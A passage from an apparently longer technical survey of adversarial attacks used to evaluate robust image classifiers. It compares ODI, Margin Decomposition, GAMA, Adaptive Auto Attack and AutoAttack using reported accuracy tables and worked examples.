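| C | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% | 16.97 |
| D | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% | 2.27 |
| E | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% | 1.98 |
| F | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% | 2.19 |

Nineteen extra random restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the random starts with ODI starts lowered it by another 0.84 to 16.97 points without any extra gradient evaluations. The ranking also changed, with defence C falling from third place to last and B overtaking A.

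### Where ODI falls short

The first ODI restart is sometimes worse than a random one. One draw of the weights may lead the run into a poor basin, and ODI's advantage appears only after several draws have covered different directions. A tester who can do only one run per image therefore has little reason to use ODI. ODI also draws its weights without using earlier results, whereas a later attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, favours directions that have already produced errors.

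Tashiro and colleagues also tried initializing with MultiTargeted's weights instead of random ones. After PGD, these starting points left the model with slightly lower accuracy than ODI's did on all three datasets: 89.95% against 90.21% on MNIST, 44.33% against 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% against 42.3% on ImageNet. This is probably because the two initialization steps already raise a wrong class's output relative to the true class's, so they begin the attack.

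The order reversed for the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that causes an error. On ImageNet, its perturbations averaged 1.32 in length with ODI, 1.58 with random starts and 2.30 with MultiTargeted starts, so MultiTargeted starts were worse than random ones. On MNIST, ODI and MultiTargeted were almost equal, at 2.25 and 2.26.

The Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted class, gave a similar result. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original. Tashiro and colleagues took its search directions from other networks whose gradients they could compute. After 10,000 queries, the median distance from the original was 0.57 with random weights, 2.01 with MultiTargeted's weights and 4.30 with plain noise. MultiTargeted's weights had done almost as well as random weights after 1,000 queries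 (7.65 against 7.57), but were behind after 5,000 (2.20 against 0.98) and improved little after that. Tashiro and colleagues take this as evidence that moving only away from the true class restricts the search too much.

### Starting one loss where another ended

A tester can also run PGD on a different loss and use the final point of that run as the starting point for the main loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* does this within a single run of 100 steps, maximizing the cross-entropy for the first 50 and the margin loss for the last 50.

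The one-pixel example from the account of MultiTargeted shows why this can work. Its logit differences were d(1) = −0.5 + 0.4δ and d(2) = −0.5 − 0.8δ, and the only error was at the left end. The margin loss leads there from the left half of the interval. The cross-entropy also takes account of the class that is behind, and class 2's difference changes twice as fast. Its slope has the same sign as

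0.4 · exp d(1) − 0.8 · exp d(2)

which is negative for every δ below ln(2) / 1.2, or about 0.58. Cross-entropy therefore leads to the error from 79% of the starting points. Running the margin loss first would lose this advantage, since half of the runs would already be at the right end, where the cross-entropy also keeps them.

The margin loss, in turn, helps where PGD with cross-entropy stops before reaching an error, as it did at (1, 1) in the two-pixel example. From that point, PGD with the margin loss reaches an error by pursuing only one of the two wrong classes.

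The order of the losses mattered in the experiments too. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss found more errors than the reverse order, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Combining the two losses improved on the better single loss by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 points on six CIFAR-100 models and 2.08 points on four ImageNet models.

Most of that gain comes from using two losses. *Alternating Objectives* also reports results for two separate 50-step runs, one on each loss and both starting from the unperturbed image. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, these runs account for about 0.77 of the 1.05 points. Starting the second run where the first ended adds the remaining 0.28 points, or 28 images in 10,000, without extra computation.

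The losses have to differ enough for following one with another to help. The paper's third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Following the margin loss with DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points on any model. Cross-entropy followed by DLR worked about as well as cross-entropy followed by the margin loss.

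As printed, the paper's toy example doesn't support the method. Cross-entropy is supposed to find an error within a distance of 0.4, while the margin loss gets stuck. But with the printed weights, the nearest error is about 0.5 away, so no attack could succeed within 0.4.

### Margin Decomposition

The margin loss is the sum of two terms, the largest wrong logit and the negative of the true logit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Imbalanced Gradients* that one term's gradient can outweigh the other's. Suppose raising a pixel would increase the wrong logit at a rate of 0.2, while lowering it would reduce the true logit at a rate of 0.5. PGD lowers the pixel because the second rate is larger. If the true logit soon stops falling, PGD has moved away from an error it would have reached by following the wrong logit alone.

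The Margin Decomposition attack by Ma and colleagues optimizes only one of the margin loss's two terms for the first 20 of 100 steps, then the full loss for the other 80. It alternates between the two terms from one restart to the next. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage as a form of initialization that takes its starting points from parts of the loss instead of random directions.

They tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, six of which appear below. PGD and ODI had five restarts of 100 steps.

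| Training method | PGD | PGD with ODI | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 54.83% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
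| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 47.23% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

ODI lowered accuracy by 14 to 24 points on the first four models and still missed many errors. A large drop after switching to ODI is therefore a warning that the model resists gradient attacks in some unusual way and that other attacks are likely to lower accuracy further. On the standard adversarially trained model, ODI did worse than random starts, which suggests that its results with few restarts are unreliable.

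Random restarts helped little on these models. Ma and colleagues ran 100 restarts of 400 steps on 1,000 images, or 40,000 gradient evaluations per image, and the adversarial interpolation model kept 70.70% accuracy. One-step attacks were weaker than PGD and an unlimited ε brought accuracy to zero, so the usual signs of gradient masking were also absent.

Three of the first four methods in the table use label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small share of the probability in the training labels. To test whether this was the cause, Ma and colleagues trained a model with and without it. Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but it did not make the model more robust, since accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

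It is less clear that Margin Decomposition is strong because it separates the two terms, since its step sizes also differed. PGD and ODI used fixed steps of 0.8 brightness levels, while Margin Decomposition began each stage with steps of 2ε, or 16 levels, and reduced them to zero. Ma and colleagues found that large initial steps clearly helped their attack.

The targeted results also suggest that the gain comes from the step sizes. MultiTargeted with the same small steps left the adversarial interpolation model at 66.30%, while a targeted version of Margin Decomposition reached 37.54%. A targeted AutoPGD on the DLR loss, which has no separate first stage but takes large early steps, reached 37.53%. On 13 of the 17 models, the two stronger attacks differed by no more than six images. Margin Decomposition was stronger by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the other four, so its first stage may still help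 on some unusual models.

### GAMA: an extra term that fades away

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss gradually. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximizes

probability margin + λ · (squared distance between the current and original probabilities)

The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in each class's probability. Its weight λ starts at 50 in their implementation and falls steadily to zero over the first quarter of the run, leaving only the probability margin.

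The extra term amplifies whatever change has already begun. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, the original probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and noise has changed them to 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12.

| Contribution to the gradient weight | True class | Leading wrong class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared distance, λ = 50 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
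| Total | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The run moves toward the third class, although the other wrong class is more than twice as probable. A different noisy start could lead it toward another class. Like ODI, the attack turns small random differences into large differences in the outputs, but it raises the wrong class's advantage at the same time.

GAMA starts from a random corner of the ball, with every pixel changed by +ε or −ε. By the linear estimate above, this moves the logits √3 (about 1.7) times as far as uniform noise does. Sriramanan and colleagues report that the corner start, the fading term and using probabilities instead of logits each made the 100-step attack stronger.

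Testers who implement GAMA should check which starting point their code measures the distance from, because the paper's equation uses the unperturbed image but its pseudocode uses the noisy starting point. In the pseudocode's version, the distance term has no gradient at the first step, so the margin alone determines the initial direction.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 models with 100 steps per run. Three of them are below.

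| Attack | TRADES | Adversarially trained, 50 layers | Carmon, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 55.60% | 53.49% | 61.86% |
| AutoPGD on DLR, 1 run | 54.18% | 53.03% | 60.85% |
| AutoPGD on DLR, 5 runs | 54.04% | 52.64% | 60.64% |
| GAMA, 1 run | 53.29% | 50.04% | 59.81% |
| GAMA, 5 runs | 53.17% | 49.81% | 59.65% |
| MultiTargeted, 5 classes | 53.32% | 49.76% | 59.86% |
| GAMA aimed at 5 classes | 53.09% | 49.41% | 59.56% |

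On all ten models, one GAMA run found more errors than five runs of either AutoPGD on DLR or Croce and Hein's boundary attack. Five GAMA runs performed about as well as a MultiTargeted attack on five classes, which takes the same number of gradient evaluations. GAMA found more errors on four models, fewer on five and the same number on one. Combining the two methods by aiming GAMA at separate classes worked best, finding 14 to 35 more errors than MultiTargeted.

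With 20 restarts, the targeted version of GAMA lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.01%. MultiTargeted had reached 53.07% with 180,000 gradient evaluations per image. GAMA needed at most 18,000, assuming it ran all 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes.

### Is switching losses enough?

GAMA and Margin Decomposition both change the loss during a run, and *Alternating Objectives* suggests that this change may itself produce their gains. GAMA's extra term outweighs the margin at first, so the attack effectively starts with a different loss. The paper tests this explanation by comparing each attack with a run that uses cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR in turn and follows that attack's step-size schedule.

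With one run of 100 steps on each of 15 CIFAR-10 models, the three-loss attack found more errors than GAMA on 11 models and fewer on two. It found more than Margin Decomposition on 13 and fewer on two. Its average leads were small, at 0.12 points over Margin Decomposition and 0.13 over GAMA. One model accounts for more than half of the total lead over GAMA, and without it the average is 0.06. Five restarts from random corners left both leads almost unchanged, so they don't depend on starting from the unperturbed image.

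The comparison supports the explanation for ordinary robust models, where an attack that uses neither GAMA's extra term nor a separated margin does at least as well. It provides little evidence about imbalanced gradients, because none of the 15 models is among the six that Ma and colleagues identified as susceptible. Margin Decomposition is still worth running a few times on a model trained with label smoothing.

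For a tester with one run per image, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss partway through is the easiest of these changes, since it needs no new loss and no random draws. ODI becomes useful once there are enough restarts to try several directions. Its two steps take 10% of a 20-step run and 2% of a 100-step run.

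## Using earlier restarts to decide how to spend later ones

Random restarts and ODI do not use the results of earlier runs. A tester who keeps those results knows which starting directions led to errors and how close each remaining image came to being misclassified, and can use both to plan the next restart.

### Stopping at the first error

The simplest way to save computation is to stop attacking an image once the classifier gets it wrong, as MultiTargeted and STARS already do. The check takes almost no extra computation, because PGD already computes the logits at every step to obtain the gradient.

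On weak models, an attack can save many gradient evaluations by stopping as soon as it succeeds instead of finishing the run. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted the evaluations for an undefended ImageNet network that classified 3,837 of 5,000 images correctly. AutoAttack broke all 3,837 with about 390,000 gradient evaluations, or roughly 100 per image. Its first run has 100 steps, so AutoAttack evidently finishes a run even if the first step breaks the image. Liu and colleagues' own attack stops as soon as an image is misclassified, and it needed only about 5,000 evaluations.

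On a robust model, most of the computation goes to images that never break. AutoAttack used 10.4 million gradients on the TRADES model and left 5,308 images unbroken. At 1,900 gradients each, those images took 10.1 million, or 97% of the total. Early stopping can't reduce this share of the work, so a tester who wants to save more computation has to guess which unbroken images are not worth attacking again.

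### How Adaptive Auto Attack works

Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack bases this guess on the margin loss, and it also adapts ODI's starting directions to the model. (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, gave almost the same name to a different tool, which searches for a suitable sequence of attacks.) It works as follows:

1. In the first restart, draw random ODI weights for every image, take seven steps of size ε in that direction, and run 25 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The PGD step size starts at ε and falls to zero.
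2. Record the ODI weights of every run that found an error.
3. Before each later restart, rank the unbroken images by margin loss and drop those with the lowest values.
4. Attack the remaining images again, with weights biased towards the recorded ones and more PGD steps.

### Learning which directions work

Let w(c) be the weight of class c in an ODI draw. From the successful draws of the first restart, the attack computes

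κ(c) = sign( sum of w(c) over all draws that led to an error )

In later restarts, it chooses the weights as follows:

- The true class y gets a random weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if κ(y) is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if κ(y) is positive.
- One randomly chosen wrong class gets a weight of −0.8 or 0.8, with the same sign as its κ.
- All other classes get random weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

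Suppose the true class had weights of −0.7, 0.2 and −0.4 in three successful draws. These sum to −0.9, so κ(y) is −1, and later draws give the true class a negative weight with probability 5/6.

The printed formula sums the weights by class number. Because images have different true classes, the sum is informative only if the tester first reorders each image's classes, with the true class in one fixed position and the wrong classes in order of their logits on the original image. Liu and colleagues arrange their detailed statistics this way.

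The formula also uses only the sign of the bias, so an average weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. With 100 successful draws, the average weight has a standard deviation of about 0.06 even if the direction makes no difference. On a small test set, the sign of a weak bias may therefore be due to chance.

To look for such biases, Liu and colleagues ran 50 ODI restarts on 11 defences. On most models, the successful draws had, on average, a negative weight for the true class and a positive weight for the class that the classifier ended up predicting, so they already led towards an error. On the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation models, both averages were positive. On a model trained with manifold regularization, the true class's average was positive and the wrong class's was negative. PGD thus tended to succeed on these three models after ODI had raised the true class's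 logit. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking.

The wrong class's average weight is weaker evidence than it seems. If an attack on an image succeeds from every starting point, and the classifier ends up predicting whichever wrong class the draw favoured, that class will have a positive average weight even though the direction had no influence on whether the attack succeeded. The true class's average doesn't have this problem.

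A more direct test compared random, adapted and reversed directions, with five restarts of 30 steps each. Of the 11 models below, four had unusual results and the other seven were ordinary robust models.

| Training method | Reversed directions | Random directions (ODI) | Adapted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Manifold regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |
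| Sensible adversarial training | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Seven ordinary models | 0.01 to 0.37 points above ODI | – | 0.10 to 0.18 points below ODI |

On the ordinary models, adapting the starting directions exposed only 10 to 18 more errors among 10,000 images. On the adversarial interpolation model, it exposed 251 more, and reversing the directions exposed 1,295 fewer. The starting direction clearly matters on that model, but the adapted attack still missed at least 356 errors, because AutoAttack lowers the model's accuracy to 36.45%.

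### Dropping images and lengthening the runs

Numbering the restarts from r = 0, the schedule for the remaining images is

share of unbroken images dropped = 0.1 · r

PGD steps per run = 25 + 5 · r

The number of steps stops growing at 50. Once the share of dropped images reaches 90%, it rises by 3.5 percentage points at a time to 97%. If the tester ranks images by their highest loss so far, a dropped image will almost never return, because these highest losses can only rise for the images still under attack.

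The following budget covers ten restarts on 1,000 images that the classifier initially gets right. Suppose the first restart breaks 400 of them, after an average of ten gradient evaluations each, and later restarts break so few that about 600 remain throughout. Each run includes the seven initialization steps.

| Restart r | Gradients per full run | Images attacked without dropping | Gradients | Images attacked with dropping | Gradients |
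|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | 23,200 | 1,000 | 23,200 |
| 1 | 37 | 600 | 22,200 | 540 | 19,980 |
| 2 | 42 | 600 | 25,200 | 480 | 20,160 |
| 3 | 47 | 600 | 28,200 | 420 | 19,740 |
| 4 | 52 | 600 | 31,200 | 360 | 18,720 |
| 5 | 57 | 600 | 34,200 | 300 | 17,100 |
| 6 | 57 | 600 | 34,200 | 240 | 13,680 |
| 7 | 57 | 600 | 34,200 | 180 | 10,260 |
| 8 | 57 | 600 | 34,200 | 120 | 6,840 |
| 9 | 57 | 600 | 34,200 | 60 | 3,420 |
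| Total | 495 | | 301,000 | | 153,100 |

Without early stopping, the same ten restarts would take 495,000 gradients. Stopping early saves 194,000 of them, and dropping images saves another 147,900. The gradients saved by dropping images would be enough for 43 more restarts on the 60 images with the highest loss.

Those extra restarts find more errors only if the ranking is good enough. Suppose 20 of the 600 images have an error that each run finds with probability 0.05. Nine more restarts on all 600 images find 37% of these errors, or about seven. With dropping, the top 60 images get 52 more restarts each, including the 43 extra ones, and these find 93% of the errors among them. Dropping finds more errors overall if the top 60 contain at least eight of the 20, even without counting what the few remaining runs on the other images find. A random ranking would put about two of the 20 in the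 top 60.

Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part with 500 steps per image. The first three training methods below build on adversarial training.

| Training method | PGD, random starts | ODI | ODI, adapted directions | Adapted directions and dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65% | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.29% | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
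| OAAT | 51.5% | 51.13% | 51.09% | 51.00% |
| Feature scattering | 52.98% | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

Most of the improvement over PGD comes from ODI. Dropping images and using the saved computation for longer runs exposed 8 to 14 more errors on the first three models and 117 more on the feature scattering model, so the ranking was still useful on at least one model with unusual gradients.

### Results on nearly 50 models

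Liu and colleagues then ran the full attack on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models. It lowered every model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 points on average, and used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The CIFAR-10 results below include one model trained with MMA, which directly maximizes each image's distance from the decision boundary.

| Training method | AutoAttack | Gradients | Adaptive Auto Attack | Gradients |
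|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.08% | 10.40 million | 53.01% | 1.78 million |
| MMA | 41.51% | 8.60 million | 41.27% | 1.66 million |
| Feature scattering | 36.62% | 8.20 million | 36.31% | 5.44 million |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45% | 8.50 million | 36.21% | 5.52 million |
| Sensible adversarial training | 34.22% | 7.80 million | 34.00% | 5.25 million |

On the TRADES model, the attack used about 336 gradients for each image it failed to break, while the targeted version of GAMA needed up to 18,000 to reach the same accuracy. Using thousands of gradients on every unbroken image therefore seems wasteful on a model like this.

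The ratio of 10.4 for forward passes overstates how much the adaptive rules save. On the TRADES model, Square Attack accounts for about 26.5 million of AutoAttack's 42 million forward passes. Without them, the ratio for this model would be about 4.3 instead of 11.6. Square Attack finds few errors on ordinary robust models, but it is AutoAttack's only protection against useless gradients, and Adaptive Auto Attack has no equivalent.

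The savings were also much smaller on the three models at the bottom of the table, with about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes. Liu and colleagues report using the same settings for every model, but the gradient counts on these three are about three times as high as on TRADES, even though fewer images survived. This suggests the attack ran more restarts on them. A tenfold saving is therefore not guaranteed on an unfamiliar defence.

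### Does a low loss mean there is no error?

Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on five CIFAR-10 models. They attacked every image for up to 2,000 steps and labeled the unbroken images hard and the rest easy. They then repeated the attack and recorded how the easy images ranked by loss. These images ranked in the top 60% after 100 steps, and later in the top 5% or 0.1%. This result supports dropping images gradually, and the schedule still keeps 70% of the unbroken images after three restarts, or 90 PGD steps in total.

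The test is partly circular because it counts an image as hard if the attack couldn't find its error in 2,000 steps. It shows that the loss helps predict which errors this attack will find but provides little evidence about errors the attack misses. The five models also include none of those on which Liu and colleagues found unusual starting directions.

A failed run reveals the height of one local maximum, and another may be much higher. In a one-pixel model like the earlier ones, let the logit differences be

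d(1) = −0.5 + 0.1δ

d(2) = −0.5 − 0.8δ

Runs that start in the right half of the interval end at δ = 1 with a margin loss of −0.4, while runs that start in the left half find an error. Suppose a second image has no error, but its margin loss can reach −0.05. After one failed run on each image, the tester would drop the first, although the next run on it has a 50% chance of finding an error.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence from 32 robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. They ranked the original images by the gap between the two largest logits, and again by the distance to the nearest error that Croce and Hein's boundary attack could find. On 30 models the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation between 0.68 and 0.85 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). A threshold on the gap that caught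 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones, so a tester could separate most robust images from the vulnerable ones without attacking them.

On the other two models, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged about 83% of the robust images. Both models were trained to maximize the distance to the decision boundary. The lower correlation was for the MMA model, on which Liu and colleagues also found unusual starting directions. Adaptive Auto Attack still found 24 more errors than AutoAttack on that model, perhaps because the loss after an attack is more informative than the gap on the original image.

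These correlations probably overstate how well a ranking works in later restarts, because they include the many images that break in the first run, which are the easiest to recognize. Later on, the ranking has to separate the remaining images, whose losses are closer together. Ngnawé and colleagues' distances also come from an attack, so an image counts as robust if the attack misses its adversarial examples.

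Ngnawé and colleagues also used the gap to estimate a model's robust accuracy after attacking only a random subset of the images. With 300 images, the average error was below two percentage points on most models. Reporting the accuracy on those 300 images would give an average error of about 2.3 points for a model with 50% robust accuracy. The improvement is small, and either estimate is too rough for comparing attacks whose results differ by a few dozen images.

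How an image reached its loss may also matter. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an attack reduces the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class. It divides the difference between the single-step and ten-step PGD reductions by the reduction that a linear model would predict, and calls the result drift.

Suppose the true class leads by 4 on two images, and a linear model predicts a reduction of 2 for both. On the first image, one step achieves the full reduction, and PGD adds nothing. On the second, one step reduces the lead by 1, and PGD increases the reduction to 2. Both images end with a lead of 2, but the drift is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. On one of Huang and colleagues' networks, 91.7% of images like the first survived a 200-step attack, compared with 33.3% of images like the second.

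A tester could therefore keep attacking images with a large drift even if their loss is low. This idea still needs testing on adversarially trained models, because Huang and colleagues used ordinary pretrained networks and very small perturbations.

### Checking the dropped images

Gradient masking can make the ranking misleading. If a run barely increases the loss, the final loss depends mostly on the logits at the starting point. The tester then drops the images on which the classifier was most confident, whether or not they have adversarial examples. Dropped images count as correctly classified, so the measured accuracy may be far too high.

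To check for this, the tester can draw a random sample from all the dropped images, including those dropped early, and give each as many restarts as the highest-ranked images received. Any errors this finds were missed because of the ranking. The tester should also run a gradient-free attack on the same sample, because gradient masking that stopped the first PGD runs will probably stop further ones too.

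A tester who checks only a small sample of the dropped images can miss many that are breakable. Suppose the tester has dropped 4,800 images, and a second attack breaks none of a sample of 300. If 46 of the 4,800 were breakable, the sample would still miss all of them 5% of the time. In a test set of 10,000 images, those 46 are 0.46 percentage points, over four times Adaptive Auto Attack's average gain over AutoAttack. To rule out ten or more breakable images with the same confidence, the tester would need a sample of about 1,240. Both calculations assume that the second attack breaks every breakable image in the sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

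If the sample contains errors, the tester should resume attacking all 4,800 dropped images. Three errors in a sample of 300 would suggest about 48 in total, but subtracting that estimate from the measured accuracy would not give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Dividing a budget among models and attacks

The same reasoning applies to choosing which models to attack for longer. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained networks with 10 steps and then with 200, which increased the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. For 17 networks, accuracy was at least 20 points lower after the longer attack. Accuracy after the short attack did not predict the size of this drop (rank correlation −0.006), but the median drift predicted it well (0.811). When only 11 networks could be given the longer attack, choosing them by drift identified 11 of the 17, compared with five when choosing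 by accuracy.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, divide a budget among attacks that search for the smallest perturbation causing an error. They count each forward or backward pass as one query and repeatedly choose the increase in an attack's budget with the largest value of

(improvement in the combined result) / (queries added)

Some attacks received only 100 or 200 queries because longer runs rarely found smaller perturbations. Scionis and colleagues chose how to divide the queries using one set of models, then tested that division on 13 others over a range of perturbation sizes. With 4,000 queries, the combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, and on up to 10 for those measured by the largest pixel change. The division is the same for every image, so this method could be combined with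 dropping.

Yao and colleagues' tool instead chooses a sequence of attacks for each defence. To choose each attack, it removes the images that earlier attacks have broken and tries many candidates on a small sample of the rest. It then keeps the best quarter of the candidates, doubles the sample, and repeats until one remains, so poor candidates use little computation. On 10 of 24 defences, these sequences produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, they were about as strong and typically twice as fast.

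## Combining attacks and judging when the search is done

When several attacks are run, an image usually counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. The combined accuracy is therefore never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it's lower if the other attacks break images that the strongest one misses. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 images and another breaks 48. If the first attack also broke all of those 48, the combined accuracy is 50%. If they have only 40 in common, together they break 58, and the combined accuracy is 42%. A tester therefore has to save the result for each image, because the overlap can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

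Running the cheap and effective attacks first leaves fewer images for the expensive ones.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would have no settings to choose. It runs four attacks, the first three of which use gradients. An image that survives all four requires the following numbers of forward and backward passes.

| Part | Runs per image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
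|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

The average number of passes per image depends on how robust the model is. Scionis and colleagues measured 192 on a model whose accuracy fell to zero, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

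**APGD.** AutoPGD, or APGD, is PGD with a step size that adapts to its progress. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or
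- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not risen since.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best point it has found. The checkpoints where it decides whether to halve scale with the length of the run, so a 1,000-step run keeps its initial step size for at least 220 steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. APGD found more errors than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The comparison favours PGD because it uses whichever of the six versions did best on each model. In most cases where APGD found fewer errors, the best version of PGD used a fixed step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking in these cases, since PGD with such large steps is close to a random search.

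**The DLR loss.** The difference of logits ratio divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a version for a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = ( z(t) − z(y) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

Here z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits, so the loss needs at least four classes. Suppose the logits are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first class is the true one, and the target is the class with logit 2. With the denominator of the ordinary DLR loss, the loss would be (2 − 4)/(4 − 2) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits stayed the same, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator gives (2 − 4)/(4 − 1.5) = −0.8, which changes with the logits.

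On individual models, accuracy under the margin loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. Dividing by a gap between logits, as DLR does, therefore makes severe failures less likely, though the two losses perform about equally well on most models.

In 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted APGD runs found more errors than five untargeted runs, by up to 12.5 points. Some of this gain must come from the extra runs.

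**FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack, Croce and Hein's boundary attack from earlier sections, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The targeted version repeats these steps for one wrong class:

1. Use the logit difference and its gradient at the current point to approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface.
2. Find the nearest points on that surface to the current point and to the original image, and move to a weighted average of the two, slightly beyond the surface.
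3. If the classifier is wrong there, record the distance from the original image and move 10% of the way back towards it.

After its last step, FAB uses three more forward passes to refine the smallest adversarial perturbation it has found. Because it records a distance, one run gives a result for every ε. FAB has no step size to tune.

Square Attack changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error.

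### What each part contributes

The table below gives Croce and Hein's results for six models. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes its outputs jump when the input changes slightly.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Errors the best part missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 2 |
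| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 24 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 109 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 194 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 217 |

On the TRADES model, the other attacks found only two errors that targeted APGD missed. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack did better than every attack that used gradients. No single attack is safe to rely on, but targeted APGD comes closest. Over 49 models, it was always less than 12 points behind the best individual attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

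Square Attack is also useful on models without unusual gradients. It was the best component attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models. On Mądry's model, it reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 forward passes. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD needed 180,000 gradient evaluations to reach 88.49%, though possibly on a different set of released parameters.

### Extra errors on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model

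On an ordinary robust model, even a large change in the attack exposes few further errors. The table shows the errors found beyond those from the short, tuned PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues. The ODI result comes from Tashiro and colleagues.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy | Extra errors per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.18% | – |
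| PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 67 |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.05% | 113 |
| AutoAttack | four parts | 1,900, plus 5,927 forward passes | 44.04% | 114 |
| PGD+MT | 1,000 × 200 | 200,000 | 44.03% | 115 |
| ODI | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% | 118 |

Together, the improvements broke 118 more images, or 2.6% of those that survived the short attack. The long PGD attack used about 12 million gradient evaluations for each extra image it broke, counting the work on images that never broke, while ODI used about 100,000. AutoAttack's row may refer to different released parameters, so its difference of a few images from the other rows means little.

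The last column gives differences between totals, and two attacks with almost the same total can break different images. The 118 errors may not include all 115 from PGD+MT, so combining the two attacks could lower the accuracy below 44.00%.

### Defences with masked gradients

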